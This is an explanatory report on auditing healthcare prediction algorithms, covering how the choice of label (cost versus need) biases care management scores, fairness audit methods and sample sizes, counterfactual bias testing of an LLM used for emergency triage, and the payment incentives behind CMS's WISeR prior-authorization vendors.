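Researchers used the synthetic version of the Optum study's data to show how a well-meant attempt to make a bad label fair can do more harm than leaving it alone. When the cost model left out race, White patients at the 55th percentile, where the hospital referred patients to their doctors, cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race as an input closed this cost gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions, probably because the model learned that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness and so lowered their scores.

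The same caution applies to other statistical repairs. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

Mhasawade and colleagues' method needs at least one label that is already unbiased, and they assumed that chronic conditions were one. A plan whose labels all depend on access to care has to collect new data.

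### Comparing the candidates

| Label | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable cost | Dated claims for emergency and hospital care, and a rule for what counts as avoidable | Misses people who suffer at home, and varies with hospital prices |
| Active chronic conditions | Diagnoses from claims or medical records | Misses undiagnosed illness, and may count mild and severe disease equally |
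| Biomarkers | Laboratory results and blood pressure readings | Exist only for people who have had tests, and cover only some diseases |
| Combined index | Several of the labels above, and a weight for each | The weights can hide a value judgement |
| Estimated benefit | A trial, or records that explain why some people got the service | Needs many patients or strong assumptions |

Avoidable cost suits an owner who mainly wants savings, and it's the easiest replacement for total cost because the data are already in the claims. In the retraining experiment at the hospital, the model trained on avoidable cost also selected more Black patients than the one trained on total cost. But avoidable cost still measures money, so a man who is in poor health during the year but never goes to hospital, perhaps because he fears the bill, will appear to have been well.

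A count of active conditions is a closer measure of need, and in the same experiment, using it captured only slightly less avoidable spending. In Medicare Advantage, however, the government pays plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses. The count can therefore reflect how hard a plan has looked for diagnoses as well as how ill its members are, so developers should be careful when comparing members across plans or clinics.

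Biomarkers depend less on billing habits, but they still reflect human choices. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function with a formula, and British laboratories used to apply a correction for ethnicity that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than the same blood test result would have suggested for anyone else. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* explains that this correction could affect Black patients' referral to specialists or eligibility for a transplant. A specification that names a biomarker should therefore name the formula too.

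#### Combining several labels

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, describe two ways to build an index. A developer can train a separate model for each label and average the predictions, or average the labels first and train one model on the result. For linear regression the two are equivalent. Averaging the predictions gives:

score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + α₃ŷ₃

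The ŷs are predictions of total cost, avoidable cost and active conditions, rescaled to be comparable. The weights α are zero or more and sum to 1.

Using the same synthetic data, the researchers measured how many selection decisions could change for a subset of the patients. When they fixed the label and compared models of almost equal accuracy, between about 1 and 2 percent of decisions could change, depending on the label. When they varied the weights on the three labels, nearly 5 percent could change. A team may therefore spend months improving its model's accuracy even though the choice of label affects more patients.

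They also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 0.05 for total cost, zero for avoidable cost and 0.95 for active conditions, which is almost the conditions model on its own. Choosing weights this way is questionable, because a group's share of places doesn't measure need. An owner should choose the weights by deciding how much each outcome matters, and then check who gets selected.

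Their most practical finding is that when the programme took the top 10 percent, more than half of the selected patients were the same whatever the weights. A plan could give places to these patients with some confidence and ask clinicians to look closely at the rest.

### Estimating benefit instead of risk

If the target is benefit, the developer has to estimate the gap between a patient's health with the programme, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). For patients with records x, the average gap is:

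τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Nobody can observe the same person's outcomes both with and without a place in the programme, so the developer has to compare different people. The most reliable method is to assign places at random. A programme with more eligible members than places can do this fairly easily by drawing lots among people with similar scores.

The obstacle is the number of people a trial needs. Suppose that 62 percent of patients return to hospital without a programme and 57 percent with one. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference in benefit between two equal halves of the sample takes about four times as many, or 12,000. The Camden trial had 800. Most plans could estimate benefit for a few broad groups, but not for each patient.

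A developer can instead use ordinary records to compare enrolled patients with similar patients who did not enrol. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both enrolment and health. If nurses enrol people who sound frail on the phone but don't record that impression, the programme will look less effective than it is.

Even an accurate estimate of benefit can mislead. *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care* warns that developers may measure benefit only in patients who follow the treatment, and that limited resources may then go to the groups with the best ratio of benefit to cost. A woman who misses appointments because she can't get time off work would look like someone the programme can't help. The plan could offer her evening appointments instead of giving her a low score.

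Staff may also ignore the estimates. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the training programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers mostly disregarded it.

For most plans, the sensible choice is probably to rank patients by a measure of health and run a trial to check that patients with higher scores benefit more.

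### Giving the specification to an AI model

A written specification matters even more when an AI model writes the code. Zhang and Coston found that models without guidance rarely allow for the effect of past enrolment on patients' costs. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong. One algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, but their risk was lower because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

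If T = 1 for people who were in the programme and T = 0 for everyone else, a developer can estimate the right quantity by training only on those who were not:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This holds if, among people with the same records, enrolment is unrelated to how they would have fared without the programme, and if each such group includes some people who were not enrolled.

With only a plain description of the setting, older models wrote suitable code in 57 percent of healthcare responses. They did so every time when the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure. Newer models needed less help, but in 40 percent of their healthcare responses without guidance, the explanation described the problem and the code did not address it. Even when the prompt specified training only on people outside the programme, just 17 of 150 responses from newer models stated an assumption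 behind that approach.

Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state the target in plain words and in symbols, name the outcome and the past decision, list the records to train on, and give the assumptions. Somebody should then check the code against this description. Zhang and Coston have not tested this advice in real workplaces, and it would not catch a poor label.

### Should a prediction make this decision at all?

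A careful specification could still make a system that nobody should build look respectable. Wang and colleagues argue against *predictive optimization* in general, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and studied eight such systems in detail, including one from Optum. They found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections applied to every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, so critics no longer have to prove harm.

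Some of their objections concern the wrong label and the gap between risk and benefit, and a better specification can reduce both problems. Other objections would remain, including that individual outcomes are hard to predict and that vendors' accuracy figures may not hold up in independent tests. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. An independent study found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

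Patients also find it hard to contest a prediction. The woman with diabetes can check whether she meets a published rule such as "two hospital admissions in the past year", but she can't check a score that depends on 150 inputs. A plan that explains and reconsiders every score loses much of the efficiency it wanted.

Care management seems to need more than a prediction, because its purpose is to change the outcome. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a prediction is enough for some decisions. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, for example, you need to know whether it will rain, not whether the umbrella affects the weather. Wang and colleagues discuss this argument and answer that they found no real policy problem this simple.

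A stronger reply is that the alternatives to a model also have flaws. Liu and colleagues discuss the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the rules and personal judgement that an organisation would otherwise use. Those rules can be crude, and few organisations test them. People also make large mistakes. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used predictions of heart attack to study whom doctors test, and checked the predictions against what later happened to the patients. Doctors tested many people at predictably low risk, who didn't benefit, and failed to test others at predictably high risk. A hospital could use such a model to cut waste and find more heart attacks, because it predicts illness rather than the cost of testing.

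Predictions have sometimes helped in practice too. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on students' data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of a system for predicting school dropouts in Wisconsin, which found little or no effect. These mixed results justify requiring developers to produce evidence, as Wang and colleagues ask, but they don't justify presuming that rules or human judgement generally do better. Wang and colleagues also point out that simple formulas staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. A plan should try such a formula first, since patients could check it.

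*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) offers a less demanding standard, under which advice is legitimate if its provider can convince its recipients and actively looks for as many counterarguments as possible. The entry in step 6 is a modest version of this if outsiders can read it.

The strength of the objection depends on the decision. Care management has too few places for everyone who might benefit, so the plan has to rank people, and a tested prediction of health may be better than the alternatives. A model that learns from past reviewers' decisions on prior authorization falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because it imitates judgements rather than forecasting an outcome. The objection is strongest when an insurer ends payment for a patient's stay in a nursing facility, because coverage depends on what care the patient needs now, and a clinician can find that out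 by examining the patient.

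## Testing the label and the model before use

Once a system's owners have written down what it is for, someone else can check whether it does that, ideally before any patient depends on it. The auditor can do this without the model's code, but needs each patient's score, a way to tell which groups patients belong to, and at least one measure of need that the model was not trained to predict.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) is the best starting point here because it concentrates on models that predict the wrong quantity. Its procedure draws on work with dozens of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and regulators. An organisation lists its algorithms, screens them for bias, retrains or drops the biased ones, and sets up a permanent team to repeat the process. Later guidance is broader. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across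 the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) offers hospitals a framework for judging whether an AI tool will worsen inequities, and *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* (2023) argues that developers, users, industry leaders and regulators can all help to prevent bias.

### Listing the models and what they predict

The playbook defines an algorithm as any number that a decision-maker sees and that is meant to inform a decision, which includes simple point scores as well as machine learning outputs. Staff may not think of a point score as an algorithm, so the auditor should ask them how they make decisions, not which algorithms they use. She can also search the organisation's databases for field names that contain "score", "risk", "index" or "predict". A senior executive should be responsible for keeping the list of algorithms up to date.

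For each model, the auditor then writes the stated target next to the actual label. In an example from Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook, the head of a health team calls a tool a "risk engine" and, when asked what variable it predicts, says it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts costs over the next year. The playbook lists similar mismatches in other tools.

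| Tool | What its users want to know | What it measures or predicts | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index, for triage | Who needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
| 6-Clicks score, for choosing where patients go after hospital | Whether a patient can live at home without help | Mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
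| Missed-appointment prediction | Who will choose not to come | Any earlier missed appointment | Some people miss appointments because they can't get there |
| Disease prediction | Who will become ill | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |

Before testing the label, the auditor should check whether the training data resemble the patients the model will score and whether the model predicts its label equally well for each group. These routine checks detect a different fault from a poorly chosen label. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate the right quantity, blood oxygen, but less accurately in Black patients.

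A model that doesn't predict cost can still fail the second check. UC Davis Health in California built a care management model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. Its researchers compared those predictions with what happened over the next 12 months, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood (*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, 2025). The model underpredicted admissions for African American and Hispanic patients, and the health system adjusted it after its first year of use, according to This Week Health's *UC Davis Health Unveils AI Model to Improve Care and Equity*. A hospital can make this comparison before launch because it needs only past records. But like a comparison of predicted and actual costs, it can't reveal a bad label.

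### Plotting need against score

To test the label, the auditor collects several measures of need, such as active chronic conditions, blood pressure and HbA1c. She sorts patients into bands by score, calculates each group's average need in each band, and plots it against the score. If the lines for two groups coincide, patients with the same score are equally sick on average. If one line is higher, people in that group have to be sicker to get the same score.

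The gap matters most near the cut-off c, where a small change in score decides who gets a place. For need N, score R and groups a and b, it is:

gap = E[N | R = c, A = a] − E[N | R = c, A = b]

Few patients score exactly c, so the playbook suggests comparing everyone above the cut-off. That gives the auditor more data but can mislead her. If one group has more patients with extremely high scores, its average need above the cut-off will be higher even if the score is fair. She should therefore also compare patients within narrow score bands.

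For a programme with a fixed number of places, the right test is whether people with equal scores have equal need, because a place given to someone who doesn't need it is lost to someone who does. Emergency triage needs a different test, because missing a heart attack can be fatal, while a quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine takes little time. At one academic hospital, the playbook's team asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then counted how often the Emergency Severity Index caught them. The index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. An insurer testing software that approves urgent requests should similarly count the urgent cases it fails to approve.

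### How many patients the test needs

Suppose the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation σ of 3 among patients above the cut-off, and the auditor wants to detect a difference δ of one condition between two groups. With a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 141 patients

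The 141 patients in each group are those above the cut-off. If the programme selects the top 3 percent of each group, the plan needs 141 / 0.03 = 4,700 scored members per group.

| Gap to detect | Patients above the cut-off, per group | Scored members, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 condition | 141 | 4,700 |
| 0.75 conditions | 251 | 8,400 |
| 0.5 conditions | 565 | 18,800 |

A plan with 1,000 members in each group would have only 30 from each above the cut-off, and it would miss a real gap of one condition between the groups about three times in four. An unfair score is also harder to detect because it puts fewer members of the disadvantaged group above the cut-off. If only 1.5 percent of them are above it, the plan needs 9,400 members of that group to find 141. But if the comparison group is very large, about 71 patients above the cut-off from the smaller group are enough.

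A small plan can pool its records with those of other plans, or ask the vendor to run the test on data from all the vendor's customers. The maker of the Optum score repeated the 2019 analysis on 3.7 million people. Counting the same patients again in later years helps less than it seems to, because a person who is sick one year is usually still sick the next.

### Who would get the places instead

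The auditor can count the patients affected by the choice of label by training a second model on another label, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing whom the two models select. A gap in average need doesn't give this count. Suppose a programme has 200 places and both models select the same 130 patients. The choice of label then affects 140 people, because switching labels would cause 70 to lose a place and 70 to gain one. Clinicians can read those 140 records, ideally without knowing which model selected whom.

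The auditor should compare the models on a measure that neither learned to predict. In the Optum experiment, each model did best on its own label, so a model trained on chronic conditions will seem better if the auditor counts chronic conditions. She should also report how much avoidable spending the patients selected by each model account for, so that the owners know before they choose a label how much the programme would lose in possible savings by using one closer to need. If the loss is small, the finance department has no reason to object.

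A buyer who can't retrain a vendor's model can still repeat the swap simulation from the 2019 study. The simulation gives places to sicker patients just below the cut-off until patients at the cut-off are equally sick in both groups.

Some swaps will happen even with a fair score, because patients with the same score vary in how sick they turn out to be. The auditor should therefore run the simulation in both directions. If one run moves 36 places from urban to rural members and the other moves 10 from rural to urban members, the difference of 26 is a better guide to the bias than the 36.

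### Setting the limit first

Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook advises organisations to suspend an algorithm if they can't reduce its bias enough, but leaves them to decide what is enough. Organisations should set that limit before they see any results, because a team that has spent a year on a model will easily find reasons to accept a gap of 0.8 conditions.

The rule also has to allow for uncertainty. With 141 patients per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.7 conditions on either side of the measured gap. Suppose the limit is one condition:

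- If the measured gap is 0.2, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the model passes.
- If the measured gap is 0.6, the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.3, so the test is inconclusive.
- If the measured gap is 1.8, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.5, so the model fails.

A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" even when the gap might well exceed the limit. A buyer should ask for the confidence interval and decide in advance what to do if the result is inconclusive. Delaying use is usually the cautious choice, but patients may be worse off if the current way of choosing them is worse than the model. The auditor can check this by running the same test on the current method.

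A model that passes still has to work on live data. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) recommends first running the model on live cases, without letting its predictions affect patients, to test whether clinicians find them useful. This is called a *shadow run*. The paper also recommends a launch review that includes representatives of the groups at risk, followed by a gradual launch.

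A shadow run can show that a model trained elsewhere doesn't suit local patients. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test in which Epic's sepsis tool missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

### The Chicago length-of-stay model

The model described earlier, which would have directed discharge help away from poorer neighbourhoods, came from the University of Chicago's hospital system. Rajkomar and colleagues present it as an imaginary case, then explain in their conclusion that they based it on real work there. Marshall Chin, a physician and co-author of the paper, gave a fuller account in *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, published by UChicago News.

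The hospital wanted to free beds by having case managers clear any last obstacles for patients who were nearly ready to leave. According to Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, in *Nature*, its data scientists began at the end of 2017 with three years of records. At first they used only clinical data. When they added other information, postcode was one of the best predictors and made the model more accurate.

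The team found the problem by asking why a patient's address helped predict their length of stay, and then working out who would get help. The postcodes with longer stays were in poor and mostly African American neighbourhoods, so the model would have directed case managers to richer, mostly white patients. Based on accuracy alone, the hospital would have had reason to go ahead.

The data scientists never established why patients from poorer areas stayed longer. These patients may have been sicker on arrival, or less likely to get the drugs they needed. The data scientists then worked with the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee on a checklist for building and using models. Chin still thought efficiency was "a worthy goal", but the design had not explicitly considered fairness.

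The rule that used the prediction was partly at fault. Even without postcode, the hospital would have helped patients who were about to leave anyway. If a case manager saves half a day for a patient who is nearly ready and two days for one who is waiting for care at home, helping the second patient frees more bed time. A better target would have been the delay that a case manager could remove, which might have served both the budget and the poorer patients.

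As another remedy, Chin suggests adjusting the thresholds so that each group gets a fair share of case managers. Even then, the hospital would not know which patients in each group would benefit from having one.

### Should the auditor remove postcode and race?

Removing a suspicious input often fails to fix the problem because other inputs carry the same information. Rajkomar and colleagues advise against relying on this approach, citing a model that could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do.

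Ceccon and colleagues propose measuring how much of this information remains by training a separate model to predict each patient's group from the other inputs. The auditor then calculates how often the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A result of 50 percent means the inputs reveal nothing about group membership, and 100 percent means they reveal it completely. Ceccon and colleagues combine this figure with measures of other faults in a "Data Bias Profile", which they describe as a proof of concept.

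A high figure means that a model could reproduce a gap in the label between the groups even if race is not one of its inputs. Whether it does depends mainly on the label. Postcode may help the model find sick people in neglected areas if the label is close to need, but it may help the model find people who cost little if the label is cost. In one experiment with a cost label, leaving out past spending improved the selection of patients. The auditor should plot need against score with and without the input instead of assuming that removal is safer.

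### Records of need also depend on access

Every audit described so far relies on a measure of need, such as diagnoses or blood pressure readings, but the playbook acknowledges that these measures also depend on access to care. In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues used to study the Optum score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. They probably had fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the true gap in health may have been larger than the measured one.

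Even slight under-recording of one group's conditions can hide a gap in need that exceeds the owners' limit. Suppose two groups with the same score have the same number of recorded conditions, and the limit is a 10 percent gap in true need. If doctors record all of the first group's conditions but only a share s of the second's, the second group's true need is 1/s times the first's. The gap exceeds the limit once s falls below 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. To pass the model, the owners have to believe that doctors overlook fewer than one in eleven of the second group's conditions. Because under-recording hides need, an audit that finds a gap despite poor access to care is more convincing than one that finds none.

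Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways, and sometimes the plan can collect the missing data. One of the playbook's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual method treats everyone without a high HbA1c result as healthy, including people who have never had the test. The partner instead trained a model only on people with results, used it to score everybody, and planned to send kits for home testing to the highest-risk people who had never been tested. Early results suggested that these people were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

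The method assumes that tested and untested people with similar records are equally likely to have high blood sugar, and the kits test that assumption. An auditor could do the same on a smaller scale by offering tests to random samples of patients near the cut-off. With about 141 results from each group, she could detect a gap of a third of a standard deviation, and the data wouldn't depend on which patients had seen a doctor. People who return a kit may differ from those who don't, so she should also follow up with some of those who don't.

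### People missing from the data

A hospital's records also leave out people who never went there and cover others only in part. Chin told UChicago News that poorer patients often go to different hospitals for different problems, while richer patients tend to have one regular source of care. A model built on one hospital's data therefore learns more about its richer patients.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, developed a way to estimate how large a model's error could be in the whole population. They proved that:

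population error ≤ average of (w × φ × ℓ) over the patients in the data

Here ℓ is the model's error for one patient. The weight w corrects for known differences between the data and the population, so it is above 1 for kinds of people who are rarer in the data. The factor φ allows for causes of absence that the auditor knows about but can't match to individuals in the population.

Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 5 percent of high-income patients and 10 percent of low-income patients. If 80 percent of its patients have high incomes, the overall error is 6 percent. Only half the people in the surrounding region have high incomes, so reweighting to match the region raises the estimate to 7.5 percent. Disability also affects who reaches the hospital, but the auditor doesn't know how many people in each income group are disabled. If the model is wrong for 12 percent of disabled high-income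 patients and 25 percent of disabled low-income patients, the upper bound on the error uses those worse rates for everyone. In the simplest case, where the model makes only one kind of mistake, the bound is 18.5 percent. The real error may be much lower, but the hospital can't rule out an error about three times the 6 percent it measured.

The auditor needs population data on some of the characteristics that affect who appears in the records, such as age and income, and averages and variances for the others. The researchers tested the bound on artificial data, on records from a national research programme from which they removed people to simulate bias, and on real hospital records. The bound stayed reasonably close to the true error.

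The bound has two limitations in care allocation. It measures error in predicting the label, so if the label is cost, it bounds only the error in predicting cost. It also assumes that every kind of person in the population appears at least occasionally in the data. If people without immigration papers never come to the hospital, for example, reweighting the data can't show how the model would perform for them. The plan would have to look for them through community clinics, surveys or home visits.

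An auditor may also have to decide whose records to collect next. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* demonstrates one approach with 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from White patients. The researchers used this small sample to choose between collecting more images from both groups equally and concentrating on one group.

### Poverty, disability and living alone

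Most published audits compare racial groups, partly because the Optum study did and partly because hospitals often record race. But the same kind of harm can affect anyone whose care costs less than expected for their illness, or whose recovery takes longer than average. A man who lives alone may need more days in a nursing facility than an equally mobile man whose wife can help him to the bathroom.

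The playbook suggests that auditors also consider where patients live, what language they speak, and whether they belong to more than one group. If a plan doesn't record race, it can estimate the racial make-up of its members from surnames and addresses, although this is unreliable for individuals. Neighbourhood income can stand in for a person's own income. Claims seldom show whether someone lives alone, so the plan may have to ask members.

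Testing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, and if each requires 4,700 members, the plan would need 150,400 members spread evenly among them. Even five separate comparisons have about a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent significance level, if the tests are independent.

The auditor should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, based on where the label is likely to go wrong. She can then search for others by predicting need from the score alone and looking for patients who are consistently sicker than predicted. If most of them live alone, for instance, she has found a group she had not planned to compare. She should confirm the finding in records she did not use for the search, because any large dataset contains some chance patterns.

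### When a language model reads the notes

A plan might instead give a patient's notes to a language model and ask how urgent the case is, or whether a request meets the coverage rules. The developer may not have trained the model on a recorded outcome for that task, so there may be no label to compare with the target. Testers can still change a fact that should not affect the answer and see whether the output changes.

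*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) applied this method to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The model used 220 records of emergency visits to a Boston hospital to rate each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Zhang chose 32 characteristics that should not directly affect the rating, such as insurance, housing, language and missed appointments, and gave each a favourable and an unfavourable version. For insurance, one sentence said the patient had comprehensive private cover, and the other said the patient was uninsured and had delayed care because of the cost.

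The model rated each case without the added sentence, then with each version of it. For 24 of the 32 characteristics, the average rating differed between the favourable and unfavourable versions by more than chance would readily explain. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences in 32 tests. Some characteristics moved the rating in the same direction whichever version the case included.

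Zhang also found one way such a shift could favour one racial group. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency, and in the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance when nurses had rated them equally urgent. A model that uses ambulance arrival could therefore move White patients up the queue even without using race.

The study is better evidence for the method than for how current systems behave. It tested one small model that is now far behind the best available, and a statistically significant shift can be too small to change when a patient is seen. Some of the added facts are also medically relevant. A triage nurse might reasonably worry more about a patient who left hospital less than two weeks ago, or one who is afraid of a violent partner. And when both versions move the rating the same way, the cause could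 be the extra sentence itself. Adding a neutral fact, such as the colour of the patient's coat, would help to separate the effect of what a sentence says from the effect of adding any sentence.

An insurer could adapt this test to prior authorization by taking real requests and changing one fact at a time. If adding "lives alone" turned 5 percent of requests from approval to refusal and 1 percent from refusal to approval, about 290 pairs of requests would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The earlier example needed 4,700 members per group because only the 3 percent of members above the cut-off counted towards the result, whereas here every request counts. The tester should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same text, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

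She should also change some facts that ought to matter, because a model that gives the same answer in every case would pass a test that changes only irrelevant facts. Living alone is irrelevant to whether a scan is medically necessary, but it may be highly relevant to whether an 81-year-old can safely go home, so she has to use the coverage rule to determine which answer is correct.

Changing single facts can miss differences that run through a whole record. Doctors may write shorter notes about patients they see less often, and adding a sentence to a record can't reproduce that. The auditor should therefore also compare need among patients who received the same rating, as she would for any other score. This comparison requires only the model's outputs and an independent measure of health, so it works even if the model never had a label.

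## Testing the reviewers, targets and payments around the model

A model can pass every test of its label and accuracy and still help an insurer refuse care that patients need, because its effect depends on how people use its scores. Suppose a doctor requests 14 sessions of physical therapy for a 67-year-old woman, and the software correctly gives the request an 80 percent chance of meeting the coverage rules. She can still lose sessions if the insurer approves only requests above 86 percent, if the reviewer has only three minutes for her file, or if her doctor's fax goes missing and the insurer refuses any request with a missing document.

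### What to audit besides the model

The auditor needs the organisation's settings, contracts and activity logs as well as its data.

| What to audit | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Every setting since launch, who changed it and why | A change with a budget reason and no clinical one |
| Staff targets | Performance goals, bonus plans and monthly reports | A goal that counts only days or refusals, like naviHealth's 1 percent target |
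| Review time | Time-stamped logs for each case | Times too short to read the file, or no longer for long files than for short ones |
| Override rates | How often reviewers depart from the software, in each direction | Reviewers almost never reverse a recommended refusal |
| Default outcomes | What happens when nobody acts or a document is missing | The patient loses the care |
| Vendor's pay | The payment formula in the contract | The vendor earns more by refusing than by approving |

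An auditor can't interpret the override rate without knowing how well reviewers spot errors. Suppose the software recommends refusing 1,000 requests and reviewers override 20 of those recommendations, a rate of 2 percent. They may have caught every mistake if the software was wrong 20 times, but they missed at least 80 if it was wrong 100 times.

Review times have a similar weakness, because a log records how long a file was open, not whether anyone read it. A very short time is therefore good evidence of a poor review, but a long time is only weak evidence that the reviewer was careful.

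### How WISeR pays its vendors

Contracts between insurers and vendors are usually private, but CMS has published the payment rules for WISeR, its trial of prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The trial began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company reviewing requests in each state. The companies are Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

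They review services such as steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS left out emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a vendor earns for refusing a request in advance:

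payment = B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q

B is the averted spending. CMS can't know what a patient's treatment would have cost, so it uses the average that Medicare recently paid when patients in the area received that service. If the patient has already had the treatment, CMS uses the amount on the actual claim instead. D is a discount for savings that would have happened anyway, equal to the share of claims for the service that Medicare's regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The payment rate is 25 percent. Q is a quality multiplier of 1, 0.95 or 0.90, depending on the vendor's score on measures such as accuracy and speed.

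With a 3 percent discount and full marks for quality, the vendor earns $2,425 for denying a request for a $10,000 service and nothing for approving it.

CMS pays the vendor only if the refusal stands. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and if the vendor approves it within 120 days, CMS pays nothing for the original refusal. If the vendor refuses the same request several times in that period, CMS pays only once. If the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal. If they win, CMS withholds the vendor's payment or takes it back.

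However, that appeal is available only if someone provides the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Many doctors and patients will probably not take that risk for an expensive procedure.

The default outcomes also favour refusal. A vendor may refuse a request because of technical errors or missing information. If a doctor treats first and doesn't send the records within 45 days of the vendor's request, Medicare denies the claim. The guide's conditions for paying the vendor don't explicitly exclude these denials, so a vendor may profit from a missing document as well as from finding unnecessary care.

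### Does a wrongful denial pay?

An auditor can check a payment formula by comparing what the vendor earns from a wrongful denial with what it earns from an approval. To use invented figures, suppose a service costs $10,000, the vendor keeps 10 percent of averted spending, and half of wrongful denials are later reversed. Before any quality adjustment, the average gain from a wrongful denial is:

0.5 × 10% × $10,000 = $500

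The vendor gains nothing by approving care. More reversals reduce its gain from wrongful denials but can't remove it, because a vendor that loses an appeal only gives back what it received. Even if doctors and patients overturned 90 percent of wrongful denials, the vendor would still earn an average of $100 per wrongful denial.

CMS argues that its rules reward getting the first decision right, because the vendor has to pay to review every resubmission. This incentive is real but probably small compared with what the vendor gains from a wrongful denial. If a second review costs $50 and half of wrongful denials need one, the average gain falls from $500 to $475. Each second review would have to cost $1,000 for review costs alone to cancel the gain.

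A penalty can remove the gain if it is large enough. Suppose auditors catch a share q of the wrongful denials that nobody reversed, and the vendor must then repay its $1,000 and pay a fine F. The vendor breaks even when:

F = $1,000 × (1 − q) / q

| Share of standing wrongful denials caught | Fine needed for each, on top of repayment |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 |

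If the contract set the fine at $4,000, auditors would have to catch 20 percent, and with no fine they would have to catch every one.

WISeR's actual share is 25 percent, so the incentive is stronger than in the example. With a 3 percent discount and half of wrongful denials reversed, the average gain per wrongful denial is about $1,213, and the lowest quality multiplier reduces it only to $1,091. If auditors caught 10 percent of the wrongful denials left standing, the fine needed to offset that gain would be $21,825.

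The guide contains no such fine, but its quality multiplier applies to all of a vendor's payments for the quarter, so the penalty is larger than it first appears. For example, a vendor that correctly refused 900 requests would receive full payment for each. A careless vendor that made the same 900 refusals plus 100 wrongful ones that stood would fall to the lowest quality band and receive 90 percent of 1,000 payments, which is the same income. Every further wrongful denial that stood would add profit, because the multiplier can't go below 0.90. If slow decisions have already put a vendor in the lowest band, inaccurate ones don't reduce its multiplier any further.

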